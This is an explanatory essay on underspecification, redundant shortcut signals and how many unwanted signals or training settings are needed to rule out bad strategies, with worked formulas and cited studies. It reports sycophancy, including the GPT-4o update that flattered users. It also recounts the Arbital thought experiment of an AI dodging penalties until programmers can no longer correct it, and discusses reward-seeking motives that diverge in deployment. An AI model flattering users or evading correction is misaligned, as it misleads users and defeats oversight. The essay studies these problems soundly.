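# Redundant predictive signals and the difficulty of ruling out unwanted strategies in AI training

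## What does it mean to rule out an unwanted strategy?

Developers train modern AI systems by showing a model examples or letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting its internal parameters so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. They don't specify step by step how the model should do its task. The training target is whatever the model is rewarded for matching, such as a label on a photograph, a person's judgement that one answer is better than another, or a reward for code that passes its tests. A model can usually score well in more than one way, and some of those ways lead to bad behaviour once people use the model outside training. For instance, an assistant that earns approval by giving correct answers could have earned most of the same approval by agreeing with whoever asked. Developers who notice such a habit can try to train it away. How well that works depends on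 how many other ways of getting the same score remain.

A predictive signal is any feature of the input or situation that predicts the training target better than chance. The intended signal is the one the developers want the model to rely on. An unwanted signal also predicts the target in training, but relying on it leads to bad behaviour when its predictions differ from those of the intended signal. Researchers usually call an unwanted signal a shortcut or a spurious feature. A strategy is a general way of using one or more signals to produce outputs.

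The standard example comes from image recognition. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a model that sorts photographs by background gets most labels right but mislabels a landbird standing by a lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces such correlations partly to the world and partly to how people collect data, as when every waterbird photograph carries a photographer's signature. The survey also notes that what counts as spurious depends on the purpose. Someone sorting the pictures by habitat would consider the background relevant and the bird a distraction, but would assign nearly the same labels.

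### An assistant trained on approval

Developers might train an assistant to win users' approval, rewarding it whenever a user approves of an answer. Three signals predict approval: whether the answer is correct, whether it agrees with what the user already believes, and whether it sounds confident. Correctness is the intended signal. Agreement predicts approval partly because users are often right and partly because people like to hear that they are right. Confidence predicts approval partly because answers on well-established matters tend to be both confident and correct.

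| Situation | Assistant relying on correctness | Assistant relying on agreement | Assistant relying on confident style |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right, evidence is clear | Confirms the belief | Confirms the belief | Confirms the belief |
| User is mistaken, evidence is clear | Corrects the user | Endorses the mistake | Corrects the user firmly |
| Evidence is unsettled | Explains the uncertainty | Backs the user's guess | Picks a side and sounds sure |

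When the user is right and the evidence is clear, all three assistants behave alike, so no score computed on such questions can distinguish them. They behave differently in deployment, when a user has a false belief or an open question. A distinguishing example is a training case in which the intended signal and an unwanted signal call for different outputs. A case with a mistaken user distinguishes correctness from agreement with the user, but if the evidence is clear, it does little to distinguish correctness from confident style.

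Distinguishing examples also help only if the wanted strategy scores higher on them. Suppose training contains 1,000 questions, users are mistaken on 50 of them, and users approve every answer to the other 950. If users would approve 25 of the 50 corrections and 25 of the 50 endorsements, the correct assistant and the agreeable one would both get 975 approvals. If they would approve 20 corrections and 30 endorsements, the correct assistant would get 970 approvals and the agreeable one 980.

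OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the assistant noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI began rolling the update back after three days.

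### Why a good score leaves the strategy open

The general name for this problem is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline responds only to that performance, it chooses arbitrarily among these models, even when one of them relies on the right features. The researchers tested this by retraining the same systems with changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with matching scores on ordinary tests performed differently on stress tests, which probe particular behaviours.

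D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, where the best-scoring model has to use the unwanted feature. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, so ignoring it could lower accuracy. In the approval example, the 975–975 tie is underspecification and the 980–970 result is structural failure. The difference matters when attempting a fix, because breaking a tie doesn't lower training performance, whereas giving up a signal that raises the score works against the reward.

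*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines a formal measure of underspecification. The measure uses the largest collection of models, among all those a given architecture can represent, that have low error on the training and validation data yet almost always disagree with one another on unfamiliar inputs. The degree of underspecification is the fraction of the whole model space, by volume, that this collection fills. Validation accuracy alone therefore cannot identify the model that will perform well on unfamiliar inputs.

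The problem also affects reward models, the networks that developers train to imitate human preferences and then use to score other models' outputs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data and found that they diverged on new data. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The human judgements used in training had therefore not determined a single reward. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that standard testing cannot provide assurance about widely deployed general systems, because networks with equal training performance can compute their outputs in essentially different ways.

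More data of the same kind does not necessarily rule out an unwanted strategy. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of responses where one is marked as preferred. In its linear analysis, an unwanted feature gains weight either because it predicts the preferred response directly or because it correlates with an intended feature that does. Both are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so adding pairs from that distribution does not remove them. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post on related work, describes a neural network whose accuracy on a test that reversed the unwanted correlations stayed at about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, as its training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

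In reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives a reward, one can work out what happens to strategies that tie. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model that follows fixed policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. The probabilities come from adjustable scores $\eta_i$ through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities. If policy $i$ earns average reward $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar{r}$, gradient ascent changes each score at the rate

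$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}).$$

Any policy that earns less than the best one eventually loses all its weight. If two policies tie for best, both gain weight, but the one that starts with more gains faster because each policy's gain is multiplied by its weight $w_i$. The policy with more weight in the initial model therefore stays ahead, and its lead grows during training.

Barzdukas and colleagues then built such a mixture from a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They trained it to respond either as "Alice", who answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and reduced accuracy on B questions to zero. The model was never rewarded for refusing B questions, but reinforcing Alice's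 answers to A questions also reinforced her refusals of B questions. A policy that answered both kinds correctly would have earned as much reward as Alice in training, but the mixture didn't contain one.

This case is artificial, but *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, applies similar reasoning to the motives of more capable systems. An AI that seeks reward, an AI that seeks good scores as a means to some long-term goal, and an AI with a mix of narrower drives could all earn the maximum reward in training but behave very differently in deployment.

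Ruling out a strategy means changing the data, the reward or the model's internals so that training no longer favours the strategy. The mixture analysis suggests this is a fairly weak condition, because removing a strategy's advantage may only produce a tie, and the outcome then depends on the starting weights. To shrink the strategy reliably, developers have to make it score worse than an alternative the model can already carry out.

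### Redundancy and two senses of "independent"

Developers can change the data by adding distinguishing examples or using several training settings (data sources in which the unwanted signals correlate differently with the target). They can change the reward, for example by subtracting points for echoing the user. They can also change the model's internals, for example by ablation, which removes a feature from the model's activations, usually by projecting out a direction.

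Suppose one of these methods completely stops the model from relying on agreement. Confident style still predicts approval, so the model may now rely on it more. This shift is called substitution here, but researchers also call it the Whac-A-Mole effect, a name that comes from experiments on image classifiers. Substitution is possible because of redundancy, the degree to which several signals carry the same information about the training target and can therefore replace one another. Signals can be redundant without being directly connected. If agreement and confident style each match the target 90% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, they match each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) because both track approval.

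"Independent" has two easily confused meanings here. Signals can be separately changeable. For example, an editor can make an answer sound hesitant without changing its content. Signals can also be statistically independent given the target. In that case, among approved answers, knowing whether an answer agreed with the user gives no information about whether it sounded confident, and the same is true among disapproved answers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses both meanings. Its interventions change one shortcut at a time, such as an image's background or a watermark, while its mathematical model assumes that all the signals are statistically independent given the label.

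The statistical assumption is convenient because it lets evidence from different signals add up. A signal that matches the target with probability $\rho$ contributes $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ to the log-odds, so a second independent 90% signal raises odds of 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. Real signals rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, correctness and agreement are linked through what the user knows, because a correct answer agrees with a user who is right and disagrees with one who is wrong. Looking only at approved answers does not generally remove that link. Being able to edit two signals separately also does not show that they vary separately in the training data.

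How much this matters depends on the direction of the error. If agreement and confident style were perfect copies of each other, together they would give odds of 9 to 1, the same as either alone, and a calculation that assumed independence would overstate how strongly they can outweigh correctness. But perfect copies are also the extreme case of redundancy, because removing one would take away no information. Independence given the target is a modelling assumption, and only measuring the actual training data can show how far off it is.

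### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy" is an early statement of the worry about ruling out strategies case by case. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a decision procedure that ranks option X highest. If programmers add a penalty meant to cover X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

The article imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that, and it moves on to cocaine. They penalise a whole list of drugs, and it considers researching a new one. They penalise forced drugging by AIs and then by machines in general, and it plans to pay humans to do it. Later it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. Each patch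 seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of further options. Eventually the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and it comes up with the idea of altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Arbital lists preconditions for this pattern. The AI must be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options (unlike tic-tac-toe), and the programmers must lack an exact specification of what they value (unlike in chess, where the rules define a win). A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the real example of Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which several times found a nearby strategy in a naval wargame after the rules changed. The post itself raises a more hopeful possibility, that an AI given enough example patches might infer the rest.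 In the discussion under the Arbital article, a commenter addressed as Paul doubts that anyone sensible would build a system to maximise a goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed" from the start.

Redundant signals lead to similar rounds of patching for a different reason. In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI already has a goal, and when someone blocks the best way to reach it, the AI turns to the next best. With redundant signals, training hasn't determined which signal the AI follows. The approval record fits both an assistant that tracks correctness and one that tracks agreement, and it would do so even if neither planned anything. A bird classifier has the same problem. Good distinguishing examples can settle which signal a classifier uses, but they do little about an AI that firmly wants happiness and is looking for a loophole. Both problems could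 still occur in one system. If an assistant came out of training with approval as its goal, it would respond to a penalty on agreement by looking for the next most pleasing thing to say.

### How many signals must go?

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether an unwanted strategy has been removed. Alavi trained an image classifier on data with one intended signal and four unwanted ones. The classifier scored 99.2% on ordinary test images but 0% on the group of images where it did worst, in which unwanted signals pointed to the wrong answer.

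A stricter standard in the same set-up requires the intended signal to govern behaviour. Each of the $k$ unwanted signals may point towards the right answer or away from it, so there are $2^k$ combinations. The intended signal governs behaviour if the model gives the right output in all of these combinations whenever the intended signal is right. For the approval assistant $k$ is 2, so it has to answer correctly in four kinds of case, including the one where the user is mistaken and a wrong answer would sound more confident. Developers remove a signal by making it as uninformative as a coin flip, and the set of signals they have removed is their coverage. How many of the $k$ unwanted signals must they remove before the intended one governs behaviour?

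## When does an unwanted signal still win after others are removed?

Alavi answers this question for a simple learner that adds up the evidence from each signal. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended signal points to the right label with probability $p$. Unwanted signal $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$, which is above one half in training but may fall in deployment, even below one half. Given the label, the signals' errors are independent. The learner receives one number per signal: $a Z_c Y$ for the intended signal and $b_j Z_j Y$ for unwanted signal $j$. Each $Z$ is +1 if that signal is right and −1 if it is wrong. The sizes of the signals in the input, $a$ and $b_j$, matter only when the training data contain no errors, a case covered below.

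### A weighted vote

The learner is a logistic regression, which gives each signal a weight, adds up the weighted signals and converts the total into a probability. Because the log-odds of independent signals add up, the strength of a signal that is right with probability $u$ is

$$\lambda(u) = \log\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

A signal that is right half the time has strength 0. The strength is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%.

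With unlimited data, logistic regression finds exactly these strengths, because its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and in this model a weighted sum can match them. The same rule applies to committees. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that the best way to combine independent experts is a vote weighted by each expert's log-odds of being right, and adds that independence is the only truly restrictive assumption behind this result.

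A removed signal is a coin flip, so its strength is 0, and the weights of the other signals stay the same. Write $s_c$ for the strength of the intended signal and $s_j$ for that of unwanted signal $j$. When the intended signal is right, the vote comes out with the margin

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{remaining, right}} s_j - \sum_{\text{remaining, misleading}} s_j .$$

The model answers correctly if $M$ is above zero.

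### How many have to go

In the worst case every remaining unwanted signal misleads, and the margin is $s_c$ minus the sum of their strengths. Removing one more signal takes a term out of that sum, so the worst-case margin always rises and worst-case accuracy never falls. It also follows that the model gets all $2^k$ combinations right only if

$$s_c > \sum_{\text{remaining}} s_j .$$

Removing the strongest unwanted signals first brings the total of the rest below $s_c$ in the fewest removals.

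Suppose the intended signal is right 99% of the time and there are four unwanted signals, each right 95% of the time.

| Unwanted signals removed | Total strength of the rest | Worst-case margin | Combinations wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.78 | −7.18 | 5 |
| 1 | 8.83 | −4.24 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.89 | −1.29 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.60 | 0 |

At most one unwanted signal can remain, so developers have to remove three of the four. Each additional signal of this strength requires another removal, so with ten signals they would have to remove nine. The first two removals in the table leave worst-case accuracy at zero, so developers who tracked only that number would see no progress, even though the margin had improved by almost six points.

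Making the intended signal more reliable is a slow alternative to removing unwanted signals, because the odds of the unwanted signals multiply. A signal that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so four of them together have odds of 130,321 to 1. The intended signal could outweigh all four only if it was wrong less than once in about 130,000 cases.

By training standards, the learner is correct to follow the unwanted signals. If only two of them remain, they are right in 78% of the training examples where both contradict the intended signal, so a model that sided with the intended signal in those cases would score worse. With all four in place, the full vote is right 99.94% of the time, against 99% for the intended signal alone. Even a majority vote among just three of the unwanted signals would be right 99.3% of the time. This is structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.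 Training examples that would expose the problem, where the intended signal is right and all four others are wrong, occur only about once in 160,000.

### Why a removal can break a case that used to work

In the table, the number of wrong combinations rises from two to four when the second signal goes. A smaller example makes the reason easier to see. Suppose that correctness predicts approval 90% of the time (strength 2.20), while agreement with the user and confident style each predict it 95% of the time (2.94). Suppose also that their errors are independent, which is only roughly plausible for a real assistant. These are the margins when correctness points the right way:

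| Case | Nothing removed | Confident style removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only agreement misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Only confident style misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

When a user is mistaken and the correct answer happens to sound confident, correctness and confident style may together outweigh agreement with the user, so the assistant gives the correct answer. If developers then make confident style uninformative, agreement may outweigh correctness, and the assistant endorses the mistake. Making agreement uninformative too restores the correct answer.

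Alavi gives the exact condition for this kind of damage. Removing signal $j$ turns a correct case into an incorrect one if and only if $j$ was pointing to the right answer in that case and the earlier margin satisfied

$$0 < M \le s_j .$$

In the example, $M$ was 2.20 and $s_j$, the weight on agreement, was 2.94. That weight was the same before and after the removal, but the assistant lost a signal that had accidentally helped correctness. An increase in sycophancy after a fix to confident style is therefore weak evidence that training strengthened the sycophantic tendency. Developers who looked only at confident answers to mistaken users might conclude that the fix was harmful and undo it, although it had raised the worst-case margin from −3.69 to −0.75.

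To check the condition, Alavi generated 200 random problems with three unwanted signals each, fitted a logistic regression to 100,000 examples of each problem, and removed the signals in every possible order. This gave 19,200 comparisons of accuracy before and after a removal. The rule correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of them. This figure overstates the rule's success, because in many comparisons it predicted no change. The 813 comparisons where it predicted a loss are stronger evidence, and accuracy fell in 98.4% of those. Because the data came from the same model as the theory, the simulations confirm the algebra and show that it applies with a realistic amount of data, but they can't show that real signals behave this way.

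They also depend on editing every training example. If developers randomise a 90% signal in only half of the examples, it is still right 70% of the time overall and keeps a strength of about 0.85. In simulations with half-edited data, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred and the removals did less good, because the partly randomised signal still gave some support.

### Edits that change the right answer

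Developers often remove a signal by editing training examples. They might replace the background of a photograph, or rewrite a confident answer in a hesitant tone. Sometimes the edit also changes what the label depends on. For example, a rewrite might drop the one correct fact from an answer that people had approved, but the answer would still be labeled as approved. An automatic validator can screen the edits, but it will let some bad ones through, which Alavi calls false accepts.

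If a fraction $\delta$ of the training examples are false accepts, the intended signal looks less reliable than it is. It now matches the label with probability

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta .$$

Let $R$ be the total strength of the remaining unwanted signals. The model still gets every combination right if $\lambda(p_\delta) > R$. Equivalently, $p_\delta$ has to exceed $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$, which converts a strength back into a probability. Solving for $\delta$ gives the highest tolerable rate of false accepts:

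$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}.$$

In the example with the 99% intended signal and one remaining 95% unwanted signal, the tolerance is $(0.99 - 0.95)/0.98$, or about 4%. At that rate, the intended signal drops to 95%, matching the unwanted one. With no unwanted signals left, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the tolerance is 50%. With two left, the tolerance is negative, so even perfect edits would not be enough.

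Alavi's simulations came close to these thresholds. The intended signal was right 95% of the time, and five unwanted signals ranged in strength from 2.5 to 0.4. With the strongest two, three and four removed, the formula predicted tolerances of 7.7%, 24.3% and 39.0%. The simulations, which tested in steps of one percentage point, found 7%, 24% and 38%. When the data were half-edited, the tolerance after three removals fell from 24% to 6%, and after two removals the model failed even without any false accepts.

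The 50% figure holds only if the list of unwanted signals is complete. Suppose developers believe they have removed every unwanted signal and accept a 40% rate of bad edits. The intended signal then matches the label only 59.8% of the time, so a forgotten signal that is right 60% of the time would beat it. A validator that seems good enough can therefore still let the model learn a very weak signal that nobody noticed.

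Unequal class sizes also lower the tolerance. If 80% of training examples have one label, the model starts with a strength of 1.39 (the log-odds of 80%) towards that label, which the signals for the rarer label must overcome. In the example, the tolerance drops from 4% to about 0.3% with one unwanted signal left, and from 50% to 19% with none left.

These formulas assume unlimited data and one particular kind of bad edit. *GRIT* (2025) addresses a related problem, where developers have a limited number of imperfect input pairs. The two inputs in a pair are meant to share everything relevant to the task and differ only in things that should not matter. *GRIT* derives conditions under which such pairs are sufficient for robustness, whereas Alavi's formula gives the number of label-changing errors that a given set of removals can tolerate.

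### One bad edit in perfect data

The tolerance can vanish when the training data contain no errors. If every signal is always right in training, the strengths $\lambda$ are infinite, and logistic regression can keep lowering its loss forever by increasing its weights. Gradient descent then approaches the max-margin solution, the direction that keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. Alavi shows that the additive rule still holds in this case, but each signal's strength now depends on its size in the input, squared ($a^2$ or $b_j^2$), rather than on its reliability. A perfectly reliable intended signal therefore does not guarantee good behaviour under this kind of training. In an experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), a linear model relied on a shortcut even though it had access to a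 perfect feature, and it was still below chance on the test data after 50,000 passes through the training set.

Suppose a faulty edit pastes a landbird over the waterbird in a photograph of a lake, and the label still reads "waterbird". If the background is among the remaining signals, this picture is exactly the worst case for landbirds, but with the wrong label. Any model that fits it must call a landbird on water a waterbird. The max-margin solution goes further. The intended signal has now been wrong once and the background never has, so the solution gives the intended signal no weight at all. (The proof also needs a correctly edited example whose removed signals all point the opposite way from those in the bad one.)

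Alavi simulated this with 1,000 training examples. One false accept reduced worst-case accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent, and ten false accepts did so after 67 steps. Accuracy collapsed long before the weights settled. With one false accept, the weight on the intended signal (with the weight vector scaled to length 1) had fallen only from 0.758 to 0.665 after 1,000 steps, and it was still 0.283 after ten million.

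A penalty on large weights helps because the model no longer has to fit every example. In the same set-up, the model could tolerate up to five false accepts with a moderate penalty and up to 30 with one ten times stronger. Genuine examples that distinguish the signals also help. Even one correctly labelled landbird on water in the training data gives the intended signal positive weight again. Perfect data are an extreme case, and in Alavi's experiments with image networks, worst-case accuracy mostly fell gradually as false accepts increased.

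### Strength matters more than number

Under the additive rule, many weak unwanted signals can be less of a problem than a few strong ones, because the outcome depends on their combined strength, not just their number. Four signals that are each right 75% of the time have a combined strength of 4.39, so a 99% intended signal outweighs them and none needs to be removed. Two 95% signals have a combined strength of 5.89, which is enough to outweigh the intended signal.

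Some signals that correlate with the label may not need to be removed. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use the example of detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In their example, kidney disease often accompanies the eye disease but doesn't directly affect the photograph, while camera quality and the patient's sex do. They prove that if the training data are reweighted to make the eye disease independent of the factors that directly affect the image, the best predictor uses only the part of the image that the eye disease itself determines. The proof requires assumptions about what causes what, but it shows why counting correlations can overstate how many signals need to be removed.

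Alavi's model has only one intended signal, but it extends directly to several. A photograph might show both a bird's beak and its webbed feet. If each signal is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, their combined strength is 9.19 when both are right. That would outweigh three 95% unwanted signals (8.83), so developers would have to remove one of the four unwanted signals rather than three. Adding intended signals can therefore substitute for removing unwanted ones, provided the new signals don't fail in the same cases as the old.

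More unwanted signals can even help if they fail at random. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, analyse a task with three classes. In deployment, each unwanted signal breaks with probability $q$ and then points to a random class. A model that gives equal weight to two intended and three unwanted signals has an accuracy of $1 - q^3/9$. Combining it with a second model that uses different signals gives four intended and six unwanted ones. If $q$ is 0.9, this raises accuracy from 91.9% to 97.3%, because an error now requires at least five of the six unwanted signals to point to the same wrong class. Lin and colleagues also saw a benefit in neural networks that classified digits accompanied by 32 coloured patches. At $q = 0.7$, two networks scored 71% and 72% separately and 79% together.

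This does not contradict the worst-case rule. Three equal signals outweigh two, and six outweigh four, so both models in the three-class task fail if all their unwanted signals mislead in the same direction. The disagreement is about which failures to expect. Averaging helps when the signals break separately, as when only one camera changes. It offers little protection when one change breaks them all, or when someone deliberately looks for the combination that makes the model fail.

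### Shared errors and non-linear models

The additive rule fails when signals' errors are correlated. If the four 95% signals in the first example were perfect copies of one another, their combined strength would be 2.94 instead of 11.78, and the 99% intended signal would win without any removals. If the intended signal were right only 90% of the time, the copies would win, and removing one, two or three of them would not help because any remaining copy would carry the same information. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the benefit of partial removal. Errors can also be negatively correlated. If two 95% signals never err on the same example, their agreement guarantees the label in training, and no intended signal of finite strength can outweigh it.

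When signals are correlated, removing one can increase the weight on another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study linear regression with fewer training examples than features, where the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data. In their simplest case, one intended feature and two unwanted ones all equal 1, and the target is 2. The learner gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Without one of the unwanted features, it gives the other two a weight of 1 each, so its reliance on the remaining unwanted feature increases by half. This is full substitution, unlike the loss of accidental support in Alavi's logistic case.

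Khani and Liang saw a similar but small effect in a neural network that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. The unwanted features were earrings and hair colour. When they removed hair colour, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

A weighted vote also assumes that each signal predicts the label by itself. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network for which this is false. The intended signal is whether exactly one of two features is present (exclusive-or, or XOR). Neither feature predicts the label alone, so no weighted vote over the two can recover the intended signal. The unwanted signal is linear. The paper proves that the unwanted signal competes with the intended one during training and eventually suppresses it. The unwanted signal inevitably dominates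 when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Log-odds can't describe this process because the network has to construct the intended signal before giving it any weight.

Networks may also rely on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one if it is easier to extract, according to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). This bias was greater in non-linear models than in linear ones, and additional layers increased it. An assistant can usually tell what a user believes from the prompt, but working out whether the belief is true may take a lot of reasoning. An estimate based only on how often agreement predicts approval would therefore probably understate the model's tendency to rely on agreement.

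## How many different training settings or counterexamples are needed?

Developers can collect training examples in which the signals disagree, instead of removing unwanted signals one at a time. One such example can count against many unwanted signals at once. The number of examples needed depends on how freely the model can combine signals and on whether the labels are reliable.

### Counting the strategies that fit

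Suppose $k$ unwanted signals always agree with the intended one in training, and every strategy follows one signal. All $k+1$ strategies then score perfectly. Removing an unwanted signal excludes only the strategy that follows it, so developers need $k$ removals to exclude every unwanted strategy. A single example whose label developers know to be right can also exclude them all, but only if the intended signal predicts that label and every unwanted signal predicts the opposite.

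Developers may be unable to build such an example, perhaps because they don't know what all the signals are. Examples in which a random subset of the unwanted signals is wrong work almost as well. If each unwanted signal independently has a 50% chance of being wrong in each trusted example, every example excludes about half of the remaining unwanted strategies, and an average of $k/2^m$ remain after $m$ examples. Reducing that average to one takes about $\log_2 k$ examples, and reducing the chance that any remain to less than 1% takes about $\log_2(100k)$. For 1,000 unwanted signals, that is 10 and 17 examples, compared with 1,000 removals.

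Models can also combine signals. One intended and three unwanted signals, each with two possible values, can form 16 patterns. If the signals always agree in training, only two of those patterns occur. A rule can give either output for the other 14 and still fit the data perfectly, so $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ different rules fit. Each trusted example with a new pattern halves that number, so one example in which the intended signal disagrees with all three unwanted signals leaves 8,192 rules. One of them follows the intended signal when the three unwanted signals agree with one another, and otherwise follows the first unwanted signal.

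A weighted vote, as in Alavi's additive rule, is much easier to pin down. To get the all-against-one example right, the model must give the intended signal more weight than all the others together, and it then gets every easier combination right too. (This assumes that no weight is negative and that the model has no built-in lean towards either label.)

| What the model can do | Trusted examples needed with 3 unwanted signals | With 10 unwanted signals |
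|---|---|---|
| Follow one signal | 1 | 1 |
| Take a weighted vote | 1 | 1 |
| Use any rule | 14 | 2,046 |

Neural networks can represent very complicated rules, but training is more likely to produce some rules than others, so the practical number probably lies between these extremes. The counts also assume that the model fits every example, but a model trained on a million examples can get one wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

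### The price of balancing several signals

Developers can also break correlations by discarding data until a signal no longer predicts the label. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly this becomes impractical. They generated logic puzzles, each consisting of facts, if-then rules and a statement, and trained BERT, a widely used language model, to judge whether the statement follows from the facts and rules. BERT has the capacity to solve every puzzle in the set, which they had shown by constructing suitable parameters by hand.

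The trained model judged 95.5% of the hardest puzzles correctly when they came from the procedure that had generated its training data, but only 57.3% when they came from a different procedure. It had partly relied on statistical features of the puzzles. For instance, a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules, so the number of rules predicts the answer. Zhang and colleagues balanced the data so that puzzles with a given number of rules were equally likely to have either answer. They did this only for puzzles with up to 80 rules, and had to generate ten times as many puzzles as they kept. With the balanced data, accuracy on the second procedure's hardest puzzles rose to 68.1%.

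Balancing several features jointly requires generating more puzzles. If a fraction $p$ of the puzzles with a given combination of feature values have the same answer, balancing keeps only a fraction $2(1-p)$ of those puzzles, so researchers have to generate $1/(2(1-p))$ times as many as they need.

| Features balanced | Share with the commoner answer | Puzzles to generate, as a multiple of those kept |
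|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 90.8% | at least 5.5 |
| Also the average length of the rules | 97.5% | at least 20.0 |
| Also the number of rules | 99.1% | at least 55.6 |

The multiples are lower bounds because each comes from a single combination of values, such as 15 facts and 58 rules, and other combinations may be more lopsided. They grow steeply, as expected when the odds from different signals multiply. If each signal is right 90% of the time and errs independently, balancing one, two and three of them would require multiples of 5, 41 and 365.

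These puzzles were also an easy case in one respect. A program could compute the right answer to each of them, so the researchers only had to generate puzzles and discard most of them. They still considered it infeasible to remove every such feature, because features can be combined into new ones that nobody would think to list.

Adding a second source of data did not solve the problem either. BERT trained on puzzles from both procedures scored 95.6% on the hardest puzzles of the same kinds, but only 55.2% on puzzles made with a slightly changed version of the second procedure.

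### Keeping only the relations that hold everywhere

When researchers pool data from several sources, they discard the record of which example came from where. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to use that record. The paper's example is a model that distinguishes cows from camels. Suppose that in one country, 80% of the photographs with grass show cows and 80% of those with sand show camels, and that in another country both figures are 90%. The background predicts the animal in both countries, but its reliability differs between them, while the relation between an animal's shape and its species stays the same.

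Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps only relations that hold in every training setting. It looks for a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$ that uses those features. The same classifier has to be the best possible one in each setting $e$ separately:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

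where $R^e$ is the average loss in setting $e$. A representation of the background alone fails this condition, because the best classifier for the second country would put more trust in grass. A representation of the animal's shape passes. Developers don't have to identify the background as a problem, but they do need settings in which its reliability differs.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for a linear case, in which the target is a linear function of stable hidden variables plus noise independent of them. The inputs are a linear mixture of these stable variables and some unstable ones, and the stable variables can be recovered from the inputs. With $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$ (one that keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs), the guarantee requires more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different settings. For 100 inputs and rank 10, that means more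 than 100 settings. The researchers called this requirement pessimistic and reported that two settings were often enough in their experiments.

### When a combination of unwanted signals looks stable

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives the exact number of training settings needed in a simple model of classification. Each signal follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label. The distributions of intended signals are the same in every setting, while the means and variances of unwanted signals change. The input is a linear mixture of all the signals, each setting supplies unlimited data, and the learner solves the invariant risk minimization (IRM) problem exactly. Apart from degenerate cases, the learner then ignores the unwanted signals if and only if there are more settings than unwanted dimensions. Otherwise, a predictor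 that uses unwanted signals can also satisfy the IRM condition, and it has a lower training loss than the intended one.

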